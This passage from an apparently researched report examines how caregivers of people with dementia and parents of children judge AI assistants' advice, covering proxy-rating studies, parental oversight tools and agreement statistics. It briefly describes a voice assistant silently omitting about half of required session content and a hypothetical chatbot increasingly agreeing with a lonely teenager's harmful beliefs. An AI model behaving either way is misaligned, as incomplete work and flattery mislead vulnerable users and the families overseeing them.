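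The raters did not need caregiving experience. Caregivers might prefer a firm answer as these raters did, or they might recognise from experience that the advice would never work at home. The checklist also counts warning signs without weighing how serious they are, and factual inaccuracy is only one of its five categories, so the study can't show how often even the general public misses a wrong fact.

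*One Question, Four Voices* (Ni, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 85 questions from an American forum for Alzheimer's caregivers. Each question had answers from other caregivers on the forum, a physician, GPT-4 and CareGPT, a version of GPT-4 that could draw on forum discussions. Another language model, LLaMA 3.3, scored the answers for politeness, emotional support and information, and software calculated the other measures. As a check, three graduate-level coders rated the answers to 15 of the questions, and their ratings correlated with LLaMA's at 0.81 to 0.86.

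The AI answers were more polite than the caregivers' and scored higher on emotional support and information. GPT-4's answers were also about 180 words longer than the physicians'. Caregivers wrote more about their own lives and when things had happened. One said that locks placed high on the doors were the only thing that had let them sleep. A caregiver with that experience could judge whether advice about wandering at night would work in a real house.

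None of the 28 measures tested whether an answer was correct. The information score rewards concrete, practical suggestions, whether they are right or wrong. Another measure used software to compare each answer's meaning with that of the physician's answer, and the AI answers were closer than the caregivers'. But such software would probably rate "take the missed tablet" and "skip the missed tablet" as very similar, although they are opposite instructions.

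Data on "preferred" answers can be just as misleading. Umucu and colleagues trained models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers about dementia care, but a language model wrote both answers and no caregiver chose between them. Their sample instructions specify accurate wording for both answers, with a cold tone for one and a friendly tone for the other. Training on such pairs can make a model sound kinder but does little to help it avoid mistakes.

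### What a caregiver has to see

The daughter can't judge the advice at all unless she knows four things.

- **The question.** If her mother asked about "my tablet" without naming it, the assistant may have given the right answer for a different drug.
- **The full answer.** Her mother may remember "skip it" but forget "and take the next one tonight".
- **What her mother did next.** The pillbox gives partial evidence of this.
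- **The outcome**, meaning how her mother was over the following days.

Omissions are hard to notice, even in a full transcript. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ARC, a voice assistant that leads conversations about mood, memory, exercise and social life. Over three days, 80 people aged 65 to 80 completed 473 sessions. Each type of session had required parts, such as helping the person make a plan. ARC delivered only about 54% of the parts based on established methods in physical wellness sessions and about 59% in social wellness sessions, even though the conversations could seem coherent. Participants still rated its usefulness between 3.6 and 3.9 out of 5 on average.

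A language model did the counting, and its figures agreed fairly well with human coders' counts on 12 sessions (an ICC of 0.74). The daughter might read one of these transcripts and see only a pleasant talk about walking more. She would need a list of what the session should have contained to notice that the plan was missing.

Participants also felt that ARC tailored its conversations to their health, rating this 3.97 out of 5. Yet its replies were only slightly closer in meaning to the participant's own profile than to other people's (effect size 0.08). The software used for this comparison may have missed subtler tailoring, such as a slower pace. Still, a daughter would do better to check whether the assistant took particular facts into account, such as that her mother lives alone, than to rely on a feeling that the advice fits.

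### When the outcome misleads

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the mother to take two tablets at bedtime, but she forgets and takes one as usual. The daughter finds her well the next morning and concludes that the assistant helped, although her mother is well only because she didn't follow the advice. The mother might instead take both tablets and, this time, show no ill effects. In either case, the daughter could come to trust advice that may do harm the next time.

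Good advice can also be followed by a bad outcome. If the assistant correctly says to skip the missed tablet, the mother may think she should stop taking the tablets altogether. The assistant's wording would be partly to blame, but its advice about the missed tablet would still be right. *ReLay* (2026) cites research showing that lay readers can misread AI medical advice that experts judge accurate, and then fail to act on it properly. The mother might also follow the advice exactly and then have an unrelated accident, such as tripping over a rug.

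A caregiver can learn little about the quality of advice from one outcome. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of an assistant's advice is wrong, and that a bad day follows 15% of the wrong advice and 10% of the right advice. After a good day, the chance that the advice was wrong falls only from 10% to 9.5%. After a bad day it rises to about 14%, so the advice was still probably right. Researchers can learn more by comparing hundreds of cases, but as Viranda and colleagues point out, they still can't tell from poor results whether a programme doesn't work or the assistant left half of it out.

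The pharmacist should therefore check the advice before hearing how the mother fared, so that the outcome can't influence the pharmacist's judgment. The daughter's account of what her mother did then helps to show whether the advice could have caused the outcome.

### What fuller review costs in privacy

The daughter has to read part of her mother's conversation with the assistant to see the question and the full answer. Viranda and colleagues asked their 80 participants to rate how comfortable they would be with different uses of their data, from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 7 (very comfortable). "Care partners" included relatives and home aides. The table gives average ratings for five of the seven kinds of data.

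| Data | Used by ARC itself | Shared with clinicians | Shared with care partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic information | 5.84 | 5.76 | 6.06 |
| AI-written summaries | 5.58 | 5.50 | 5.06 |
| Chat history | 5.59 | 5.34 | 4.79 |
| Voice recordings | 5.21 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| Life memories | 5.04 | 4.14 | 4.59 |

On average, participants were slightly comfortable with care partners seeing their chat history and more comfortable with ARC using it. Opinions varied widely, with a typical spread of 1.9 points around the average of 4.79, so the average is a poor guide to what any one person would accept. Across all seven kinds of data, the average difference between clinicians and care partners could be due to chance.

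These ratings were also hypothetical, since no family member actually read a participant's data. Participants rated ARC's own use of their data and the sharing of it with other people on different days. Most had used AI chatbots before and reported few problems with memory or thinking, so they could decide for themselves whether to share their data. A woman with moderate dementia may not be able to, and her daughter could end up giving herself permission to read her mother's data.

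The log may also contain things the mother never meant her daughter to read, such as worries about money, questions about incontinence or complaints about the daughter. If the mother knows her daughter reads everything, she may stop asking the questions that embarrass her most. Parents who want to read a teenager's chats face a similar problem.

A summary shared in place of the chat history can leave out the words a caregiver needs to recognise bad advice. For example, "discussed a missed tablet" would omit an instruction to take two. Participants were also not reliably more comfortable sharing summaries than chat history after the researchers averaged ratings across recipients and corrected for multiple comparisons.

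Sharing only the exchange about the tablet, with the mother's agreement if she can give it, is less intrusive. The daughter can check it against the pillbox and her mother's routine, then pass it to a pharmacist with the medicine list. Viranda and colleagues recommend letting users set, and later change, separate permissions for the assistant's own use of their data and for sharing it with clinicians or care partners. The mother could then let her daughter see questions about medicines while keeping her conversations about her late husband private.

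## Parents judging AI help for children and teenagers

Parents answer fewer questions for a child as the child grows up, whereas a daughter who answers for a mother with dementia takes over more as the illness advances. Parents answer nearly every question about a three-year-old, but the parent of a fifteen-year-old may not even know that there was a conversation with an AI assistant to judge.

Suppose a 14-year-old boy asks a chatbot what to do about friends who have stopped answering his messages, and it suggests that he talk to one of them alone at school. A researcher later asks his father whether the chatbot helped. Unlike a caregiver who can check a pillbox to see whether someone took their medicine, the father has no physical evidence to check. His son could answer for himself, but may not want his father to know that he asked the chatbot.

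### How far parents and children agree outside AI

Agreement between children and the adults around them is usually weak. In 1987 Achenbach and colleagues pooled 119 studies, published between 1960 and 1986, in which different people reported on the same child's emotional and behavioural problems. *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques* describes the agreement they found as low to moderate. The correlation between parents' and children's reports was 0.25, according to *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children*, a study of a short questionnaire about such problems. This means the two sets of reports share only about 6% of their variation.

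De Los Reyes and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2015 with 341 newer studies and found an average correlation of 0.28. This figure covers every pairing of informants, including teachers, so it doesn't describe parents and children alone. Still, the measured agreement had barely changed after almost three decades of further research.

Agreement was slightly better on problems that other people can see, such as aggression (0.30), than on worry and sadness (0.25). It was also better between people who see the child in the same setting, such as a mother and a father. Studies of the longer questionnaires related to the Brief Problem Monitor found a correlation of 0.19 between children's and parents' total scores and 0.33 between parents' and teachers', even though parents and teachers see the child in different settings. This suggests that the father should be a little better at judging whether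 his son has gone back to football practice than whether he feels lonely.

Parents and children can differ over the child's quality of life even when the child has no illness or diagnosis. A parent's own quality of life may also affect how they rate the child's, as seems to happen with dementia caregivers.

Parents can err in either direction. Children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) often rate their own quality of life higher than their parents do. In *Cross-informant ratings on emotional and behavioral problems in Nepali adolescents*, by contrast, parents and teachers reported fewer problems than the adolescents themselves. One possible reason is that a restless child's difficulties disturb other people, while a worried teenager can keep quiet about them. In Nepal, the size of the disagreement also varied with gender, caste or ethnic group, family conflict and school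 performance. A fixed correction would therefore work no better for parents' ratings than for other caregivers' ratings.

All these findings concern a child's problems or quality of life in general, which is a much broader subject than a single chatbot reply. A parent who sat beside the child during the conversation might judge the reply more accurately than these figures suggest, but one who wasn't there would probably do no better and might do worse.

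### Two ways of answering the same teenager

Parents and teenagers have judged the same AI conversations in at least one experiment. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 parent-child pairs in the United States, with children aged 11 to 15. Parent and child both read two short transcripts, in random order, in which a student tells a chatbot that their school project group ignored their ideas.

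The "relational" chatbot answers like a friend, saying that it cares, is proud of the student and will always be there to listen. The "transparent" chatbot is polite but points out that AI has no feelings, and talks about what many students experience. Both encourage the student to raise the matter with the group, and in both transcripts the student decides to try the next day.

The readers then chose between the two. Kim and colleagues left out the 31 adolescents and 19 parents who wanted neither chatbot or weren't sure.

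| Choice | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

Parents were twice as likely as adolescents to choose the transparent style, but more than half of parents still preferred the relational one. Kim and colleagues found a small overall difference between the two groups, with a Cramér's V of 0.184 on a scale from 0 (the groups choose alike) to 1 (their choices differ as much as possible).

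These are group totals, so they don't show how often parents agreed with their own child. If parents' choices were unrelated to their children's, they would still have matched in about 43% of families. The percentages in the table would allow a match in as many as 85%. A developer could use the totals to predict roughly what parents as a group will prefer, but the father can't use them to work out what his son would choose.

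It is also unclear whose preference the parents gave. Kim and colleagues say in one place that parents chose for their adolescent, and in another that all participants chose the chatbot they would like to use in their own lives. As with the two perspectives in dementia research, a parent could well choose differently for their child than for themselves.

The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

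| Quality | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Likable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The adolescents probably found the friendlier chatbot somewhat more helpful, although Kim and colleagues conclude that they found the two styles similarly helpful because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). The gap in helpfulness is 0.41 points, which is wider than the 0.31-point gap in trust that they accept as real. Their test came from a model that could also adjust for age, gender and parents' education. A plain comparison of the published averages, given their spread and the number of adolescents, would put the gap in helpfulness well beyond what chance would likely produce.

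### Who preferred the friendlier chatbot

Adolescents who chose the relational style reported, on average, poorer family relationships than those who chose the transparent style (46.6 against 51.9), more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9). On these scales, 50 is the average for young people and most scores lie within about 10 points of it. Adolescents who chose the relational style also had poorer relationships with other children than those who liked both styles equally. They seemed somewhat more isolated as well, but that difference was too uncertain to rely on.

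Parents supplied the scores for family and peer relationships, while the adolescents reported their own stress and anxiety. Because both sources show the same pattern, a parent's gloomy view of the child can't be the whole explanation. Only depression showed no clear link with the choice of chatbot, and Kim and colleagues suspect that this is because they asked parents about it instead of the adolescents. The weak agreement between parents and children on sadness makes that plausible.

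Only about 35 adolescents chose the transparent style, so comparisons with them are rough. The study also collected data at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether unhappy teenagers are drawn to warm chatbots, heavy use makes some teenagers unhappier, or something else causes both.

If the teenagers with the fewest people to talk to are the most drawn to a chatbot that says it cares, their high ratings may reflect how much they needed company. Kim and colleagues worry that these teenagers may come to rely on the chatbot emotionally, though they did not measure reliance. They also accept that a supportive conversation may help those who have little other support.

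### Why neither preference shows which style helps

The adolescents and parents in the experiment read about an invented student rather than using either chatbot for a problem of their own, and the transcripts end before the student speaks to the group. To find out which style helps, researchers would have to let teenagers with real problems use one chatbot or the other, then check whether they raised the problem with someone, how that went, and how they felt some weeks later.

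The student's words also differ between the transcripts. In the relational one, the student calls the day "awful" and thanks the chatbot halfway through, while in the transparent one the student says the day "wasn't good" and never thanks it. Readers who see a grateful student may conclude that the chatbot did well. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that differences they did not measure, such as warmth, may have affected the ratings.

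Parents and adolescents had different but reasonable grounds for their choices. In their written comments, parents who preferred the transparent style often stressed that young people need reminding that AI has no real feelings. Some adolescents also liked the transparent chatbot's honesty. Parents who preferred the relational style tended to picture a lonely or anxious child. A parent may be judging how a year of such conversations would affect a child, while the child is judging how this one feels. The parent could be right to worry about the long-term effect even if the child did feel better that evening.

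### What worries parents when they read an exchange

The conversations in that experiment were harmless. To find out how parents react to more doubtful ones, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, showed 12 simulated exchanges to 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. Each exchange consisted of one message from a child and one answer. The children asked, for example, how to open a door without a key, get past a school's internet filter or write a mean joke about a classmate, and one wrote "I love you."

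A small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, wrote the questions and answers. From 66 candidates, the researchers kept those that a separate group of four parents found realistic but disagreed about. They then dropped three that had caused no concern, which left 12. Because the researchers chose the set to provoke mixed reactions, it can't show how often ordinary conversations would worry a parent.

The parents worried most often about the child. Twenty of the 24 said that a question might reveal harmful intentions, however well the chatbot answered it. One parent said that a child who asked about starting a small fire needed attention right away, even though the chatbot had refused to help. Five parents saw signs that a child was relying too much on the chatbot.

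Parents criticised the answers too, mostly for what they left out. Thirteen felt that the chatbot had failed to consider why the child was asking. For example, it refused to explain how to open a door but didn't ask whether the child was locked out. Eight found some answers unsuitable for the child's age, usually because they were too complex. One thought "asphyxiation" was too hard a word for a warning about gas from a stove. Five disliked suggestions that could give a child new ideas, such as trying something at home that the school had blocked.

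Some of these judgments draw on knowledge that an expert reader would lack. A father may know that his son lost his key on Tuesday, or that the boy has never heard the word "asphyxiation". But parents who find a question alarming may rate the answer lower because of it. In the fire exchange, refusing was probably the chatbot's most helpful option, but parents were still deeply worried. Researchers should therefore ask parents separately whether the child's question is worrying and whether the answer dealt with it well.

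No child rated the exchanges, so nobody knows whether children would have found the refusals clear, the warnings frightening or the explanations too long. Driscoll and colleagues left children out because some of the material might have been unsuitable for them, and they call for later studies to include them. The parents also had to guess what a fictional child was thinking. If the messages had come from their own child, they would have known more and perhaps felt more alarmed.

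Real conversations are usually longer than one question and one answer. In a pilot with another four parents, Driscoll and colleagues tried exchanges with several turns, which took three to five times as long to review. The parents raised much the same concerns as with the short ones, so the researchers used short ones to cover more topics. That made sense for their purpose, but some harms only appear after many turns. For example, a chatbot may agree a little more readily each time a lonely teenager says that nobody likes him, and end up confirming a belief it should have questioned.

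The extra time also limits how much parents can check at home. If a parent needs two minutes to check a single question and answer, a longer conversation would take six to ten. If a teenager had one such conversation a day, the parent would need 42 to 70 minutes a week to check them all.

### What parents know about their children's use

Many parents would not know that their teenager had any chatbot conversations to read. In autumn 2025, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 1,458 parents of 13- to 17-year-olds whether their teenager used AI chatbots. In the results, published in February 2026, 51% of parents said yes, whereas 64% of teenagers said they used them.

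About three in ten parents weren't sure whether their teenager used chatbots, while only 18% said that their teenager did not. The unsure parents alone could account for the whole gap of 13 percentage points, so the gap doesn't mean that parents were wrongly denying their teenagers' chatbot use. Unsure parents are less of a problem for researchers than parents who are confidently wrong, provided the questionnaire offers "I don't know" as an answer.

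Parents' attitudes may also affect their answers. Only 18% of parents told Pew they would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with about eight in ten for looking up information. Emotional support or advice was the only use Pew listed that a majority of parents opposed. Three in ten parents in lower-income households were comfortable with it.

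This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which 53% of parents preferred the chatbot that offered friendship. Pew asked whether parents would accept this use at all, while the parents in the experiment chose between two chatbots that were both already giving support. Almost all of those parents had used chatbots themselves, and 52% had tried apps designed for AI companionship, so they may have been more open to the idea than most parents. A father who disapproves of such use may call the chatbot's reply to his son unhelpful without considering what it said. Asking him beforehand whether he approves would make his rating easier to interpret.

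### What Meta and OpenAI show parents

The main tools for parents show less than many parents expect. Meta described one such tool in April 2026 in *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*. Parents who supervise a teenager's Facebook, Messenger or Instagram account see a list of topics the teenager has asked Meta AI about in the past seven days. Tapping a topic shows narrower categories, such as fitness, physical health and mental health under "Health and Wellbeing". The list includes topics on which Meta AI declined to answer.

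On 5 October 2026, Meta began extending the list of topics to its separate Meta AI app. Parents there also see the topics "but not the conversations themselves" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). In April, Meta was still developing alerts for parents whose teenagers try to talk to Meta AI about suicide or self-harm.

A parent can link accounts with a teenager who uses ChatGPT, but according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, this doesn't let the parent read conversations or see what the teenager is doing. OpenAI notifies the parent only if trained staff find a serious concern about self-harm or signs that could point to an eating disorder, or if OpenAI closes the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence. The message briefly describes the type of concern and may suggest where to find support. It never includes the conversation,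 and OpenAI's support staff can't provide it either.

Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time, which stops the alerts, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so. Some protection continues without a linked parent. OpenAI automatically gives a version with stronger safeguards to people who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom its system judges to be under 18. It launched this version in August 2026 with *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*.

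Both companies can change these tools at short notice, so researchers who use them should record what the tools showed parents on the day the parents answered.

### Judging from topics, alerts or full text

The table shows what the father could work out about his son's question from each kind of information.

| What the father has | What he can judge | What he still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A list of topics | That his son asked about something like mental health that week | The question, the answer and whether his son was asking about himself |
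| An alert | That there may be a serious danger, and of what kind | What his son wrote and whether the replies helped or made things worse |
| No alert | Almost nothing | Whether there was a conversation at all |
| The full text | Whether the reply suited his son, used words he knows and pointed him to someone he trusts | Whether his son followed the advice and how it turned out |
| His son's own account | How the conversation felt and what he did afterwards | Whether the advice was sound, and what his son left out |

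A father who sees only the topics of his son's conversations with an AI can easily misread them. "Mental health" might mean that the boy is in trouble or that he has a biology essay to write. The label might also be misleading, since a system could easily file a question about friends at school under "School". The father can't judge the quality of a reply from its topic, so a researcher should not ask him to rate the help on that basis. The topic can still give him a reason to ask his son how things are going.

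Alerts are meant to prompt action and are a poor basis for a rating. An alert about self-harm calls for an immediate conversation with the child, whatever the chatbot said. The absence of an alert is even less informative, because OpenAI warns that its alerts may not catch every concern, and they don't cover ordinary bad advice. If a chatbot told the boy every evening for a month to forget his friends and stay at home, the father might never receive an alert.

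The father would need the full text to judge the reply itself. If his son had named the friend the AI told him to approach, the father might notice that this friend started the trouble. But neither Meta's topic list nor OpenAI's account link shows parents the text, so he could read it only if his son showed it to him or he looked at his son's device. Even then, he would have to rely on his son to tell him what happened at school the next day.

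### How the balance changes with age

Parents have to judge most things for the youngest children, but they are also often present. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 10 American parents of children aged 4 to 15 about AI that would join in make-believe games. The parents thought the AI might help them join family play or let more children enjoy it, but they feared that their children would become attached to the AI, use their own imagination less and spend less time with other people.

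These parents were reacting to a description and two illustrated scenes, so their hopes and fears are not findings about children. But some of them would be easy to check with a real product. A parent who is often in the room can see whether a child still invents stories when the toy is off, or has begun to prefer the toy to her brother. The four-year-old is still the best source on whether the game was fun. Oh and colleagues point out that parents watch their children's interests and play habits over years, but that their views can't replace the children's own.

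Researchers on child mental health expect to hear from the child or a second adult even when the child is quite young. *Measurement issues in longitudinal studies of mental health problems in children*, a review of long-term studies of children with developmental conditions such as ADHD and autism, accepted a single informant only where the children's average age was under six. Of the studies reviewed, 8% had a good reason to rely on one informant and 12% used several. The reviewers rated the remaining 80% as at high risk of bias. They chose the cut-off of six without testing it, but it fits the earlier evidence on when children begin to answer for themselves.

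Children can take over different parts of judging AI help from their parents at different ages. Young children can soon say whether a reply was kind or confusing, but a parent may still have to check whether they understood it. Over the school years, children get better at reporting what they did with the advice, much of which happens where parents can't see it. Parents remain important for judging safety, because a thirteen-year-old may feel comforted by a chatbot that encourages him to avoid everyone. At every age, it takes an expert to judge whether medical or legal advice is correct.

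The parents in the study by Driscoll and colleagues seem to want a similar shift. Those with younger children more often asked to read complete conversations, while those with older children leaned towards alerts. Across all ages, 20 of the 24 wanted alerts about worrying activity and 13 wanted access to full transcripts. However, no one has shown that families do better when parents get these alerts or transcripts.

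Age is also only a rough guide. One parent said that she would supervise her younger son differently because he had a different personality. A sixteen-year-old with a severe learning disability may need a parent to answer questions that most ten-year-olds can answer alone. It makes sense to ask the child first, as with the mother who had dementia. OpenAI's controls, however, go by age and end when the company identifies the user as 18 or older.

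### Why reading the conversations may stop a teenager asking

The boy may have turned to the chatbot because he didn't want to tell his father. OpenAI gave a related reason for its alerts in *Introducing parental controls*, noting that some teenagers turn to ChatGPT "during hard moments". Teenagers who expect a parent to read everything may keep their most serious questions to themselves. Those could include questions about sex, self-harm or violence at home, and in the last case the parent may be the person they fear.

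Some parents in the study by Driscoll and colleagues wanted to reduce detailed monitoring as their children grew, so that older ones could look for help with sensitive matters without fearing constant review. Others thought safety should come first. One said he did not want to stop his children from learning but had to protect them from harming themselves. This fear has some basis, since Kim and colleagues note widely reported cases of adolescents who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots.

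How much monitoring discourages teenagers is unknown. Driscoll and colleagues asked parents but no teenagers, and they leave its effect on children's willingness to confide to future research. The older adults who tested the voice assistant ARC were on average slightly comfortable with relatives seeing their chat history, but a teenager who depends on his parents has more to lose. The effect probably also depends on what parents can see. An alert limited to serious danger keeps ordinary embarrassing questions private, while a list of topics exposes more of them. Meta's list includes questions that its assistant declined to answer, so a teenager might reveal a worry to his parents without getting any help with it.

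Monitoring can bias the evidence that parents collect through it. Suppose a boy asks a chatbot 20 questions a month, five of them about being lonely. When he finds out that his father reads the log, he moves those five to another app. His father now sees 15 harmless questions with good answers and concludes that his son is fine and the chatbot is helpful, without having seen the questions that mattered most. This bias may be greatest in families that get on badly, and according to Kim and colleagues, teenagers from such families are also more drawn to chatbots that act like friends.

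Driscoll and colleagues suggest making privacy the default, with parents gaining access only for a stated purpose and a limited time. In their example, a chatbot alerts a parent to something worrying and encourages a short talk with the child. The parent sees more only if necessary and with the child's knowledge, and access shrinks again once the worry has passed. Their study did not test this arrangement with families. It would work less well for a child whose parent is the danger, which is a reason to include another trusted adult.

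The least intrusive way for a researcher to find out whether the chatbot helped the boy is to ask him first, without his father in the room. He can then decide whether to show anyone his conversations. If he picks one that went well, it is weak evidence about the rest, but an adult can at least check whether its advice was sound. His father can report what he has seen without reading the conversations, such as whether his son has been going out again or sleeping badly.

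He could also talk to his son about it. Roughly four in ten parents told Pew that they had never discussed chatbots with their teenager. Meta offers supervising parents open-ended questions for these conversations, written with the Cyberbullying Research Center, a group that studies online abuse among young people. The boy may just shrug if asked, "Do you ever ask it about things with friends?", but he would have a chance to say whether the advice was useful.

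## Testing a caregiver's ratings against the recipient's

Before relying on caregivers' ratings, a researcher can test them on recipients who can still answer for themselves. For example, if mothers who get advice from an assistant and the daughters who care for them both rate that advice, the researcher can see how far apart each pair's ratings are, and whether a formula can correct the daughters' errors. The published comparisons described here concern health and quality of life.

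### Collecting the pairs

1. The researcher asks each recipient and caregiver about the same piece of advice, with the same question and scale and within the same day if possible. The caregiver also needs to know whether to give an opinion or a prediction.
2. The two answer separately. A daughter who hears her mother say "eight" may repeat it, and a mother may be kinder about the assistant if her daughter bought it.
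3. Before looking at any ratings, the researcher decides how large a difference would be acceptable.
4. The researcher compares the two averages.
5. The researcher then compares the ratings within each pair.

Step 3 is easy to skip. *Application of Mixed Effects Limits of Agreement*, a study of devices that measure breathing rate, advises setting the acceptable range beforehand so that the results can't influence it. The right range depends on the use. A two-point error on a ten-point scale may not matter to a family checking whether an assistant is roughly satisfactory, but it would matter to a developer choosing between two versions that differ by half a point.

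Lapin, Cohen and colleagues (2023) present the ISOQOL checklist for proxy reports in *Development of consensus-based considerations for use of adult proxy reporting*. They cite a US government health research agency's advice to establish how closely patients' and proxies' answers to a questionnaire agree before using proxies. They accept that this is sometimes impossible, for instance when the patients in a study never answer for themselves.

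### Limits of agreement and weighted kappa

To find the limits of agreement, the researcher subtracts the caregiver's rating from the recipient's in every pair. The next step is to calculate the average of these differences and their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread. The limits are:

mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

The number 1.96 comes from the bell-shaped normal distribution, in which about 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. *Group-sequential analysis may allow for early trial termination* notes that the method assumes the differences follow this distribution.

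About 95% of pairs of ratings fall inside the limits of agreement however badly they agree, because poor agreement makes the limits wider. According to Römhild and colleagues, Bosboom and colleagues overlooked this in their study of people with Alzheimer's disease. Bosboom's team judged the agreement acceptable because no more than 5% of pairs fell outside the limits. For caregivers' predictions, the limits ran from −9.5 to 15 points on a questionnaire whose scores span 39 points.

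Weighted kappa suits answers with a few ordered options, such as poor, fair, good and excellent. Plain kappa treats all mismatches alike, whereas weighted kappa counts "poor" against "excellent" as a bigger disagreement than "good" against "excellent". The formula is:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If mothers and daughters differ by 0.6 steps on average, and matching the same answers at random would give an average difference of 1 step, weighted kappa is 1 − 0.6 ÷ 1, or 0.4. Some researchers square each difference first, which makes large mismatches count for more, so researchers should state which version they used. Römhild and colleagues call agreement very good if weighted kappa is above 0.80, good if it is above 0.60, moderate above 0.40, fair above 0.20, and otherwise poor.

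### One gap that a constant can correct and one that it can't

In this invented example, ten recipients rate an assistant's help from 0 to 10. Two caregivers, one from group A and one from group B, rate the same help for each recipient. Each difference is the recipient's rating minus the caregiver's.

| Recipient | Caregiver A | Difference | Caregiver B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
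| 7 | 6 | 1 | 10 | −3 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 8 | −2 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 | −4 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 10 | −1 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 9 | −3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The recipients' ratings average 7.3. Group A's ratings average 5.7 and group B's average 7.3, so a researcher who looked only at averages would prefer group B.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
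| Mean difference | 1.6 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the differences | 0.52 | 2.94 |
| Limits of agreement | 0.6 to 2.6 | −5.8 to 5.8 |
| Correlation with recipients | 0.92 | −0.33 |
| Weighted kappa (differences not squared) | 0.18 | −0.27 |

Caregivers in group A always rate the help one or two points lower than the recipient does. Adding 1.6 to each caregiver's rating brings it within 0.6 points of the recipient's.

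Adding a constant to group B's ratings cannot correct them, because the mean difference is already zero. Some of these caregivers rate four points too high and others four points too low, and a researcher cannot tell which from a rating alone. Group B's ratings are off by an average of 2.6 points. A researcher who ignored them and assumed that every recipient would say 7.3 would be off by an average of only 1.1.

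Weighted kappa can hide this contrast. Group A's kappa of 0.18 counts as poor because kappa treats a constant gap as disagreement. Weighting by squared differences would give 0.50, which counts as moderate. If the researcher added two points to each of group A's ratings, the original kappa would rise from 0.18 to 0.71, which counts as good. A low kappa therefore doesn't show whether a caregiver's ratings are useless or just too low, so the researcher has to look at the differences between the caregiver's and recipient's ratings.

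Adding a constant to caregivers' ratings also fails when the gap between caregiver and recipient changes along the scale. *TRIAGE*, which covers the assessment of AI models in medicine, gives the example that two methods sometimes agree at low values but differ at high ones. If caregivers' ratings matched recipients' at the low end but fell below them at the high end, adding the average gap would make low ratings too high and leave high ratings too low. Plotting the difference between each pair's ratings against their average would show this pattern.

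Ten pairs are also too few for a real study. A rough 95% confidence interval for group B's upper limit of 5.8 runs from about 2 to 9.5. With 100 pairs and the same spread, the limit would be uncertain by about one point either way. The researcher should then test the correction on new pairs, since a constant always fits best on the ratings used to calculate it.

### Counting unmet needs

Some questions have only two answers, such as whether a recipient has an unmet need. In a second invented example, 20 of 100 recipients have an unmet need. Caregivers report one for 14 of those 20 and for 24 of the 80 who have none.

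| | Unmet need | No unmet need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver flags a need | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Caregiver flags none | 6 | 56 | 62 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of recipients with an unmet need whom caregivers flag, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Specificity is the share of recipients without an unmet need whom caregivers do not flag, here 56 of 80, also 70%. Yet only 14 of the 38 flags, or 37%, are correct. Recipients without an unmet need outnumber those with one by four to one, so caregivers raise more false alarms (24) than correct flags (14). The false alarms also inflate the estimated share of recipients with an unmet need to 38%, when the true share is 20%.

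If the researcher knows the sensitivity and specificity, a formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.38 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.70 − 1), which is 0.08 ÷ 0.40, or 20%. The formula corrects the total but doesn't show which 14 of the 38 flags are correct. A family whose caregiver raised a flag knows only that the chance of an unmet need is 37%, up from 20%. If the caregiver raised none, the chance is about 10%.

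These errors also make improvements hard to see. Suppose a better assistant halves the number of recipients with unmet needs, from 20 in 100 to 10. The same caregivers would flag 7 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90, so their figure would fall only from 38% to 34%.

All these figures depend on who decides that a need exists. If the recipients' own answers are the standard, some of the 24 false alarms may be real needs that the recipients overlook, as with the mother who doesn't notice that her daughter fills the pillbox. If eight of the 24 were real needs, 22 of the 38 flags would be correct, or 58%. For needs that leave visible evidence, an independent check is a better standard than either person's answers.

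### Real pairs in dementia care

The largest of these comparisons, by Römhild and colleagues, looks more like group B than group A. In their European data, 1,330 people with dementia rated their own quality of life at an average of 33.2 on the QoL-AD, which runs from 13 to 52, while their caregivers rated it at 29.8. The limits of agreement ran from 15.7 points below the person's own rating to 8.5 points above it, far beyond the 3 points the researchers had decided to accept.

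Adding the average gap of 3.4 points to every caregiver's rating would remove the overall bias, but the limits would still be about 12 points either way. The self-ratings have a standard deviation of 6.1, so a guess of 33.2 for everyone would also be within about 12 points 95% of the time. For an individual, the corrected rating is therefore hardly closer than a guess made without asking the caregiver. Judging by the published spreads, a formula that also pulled extreme ratings towards the average would narrow the range to about 11 points either way.

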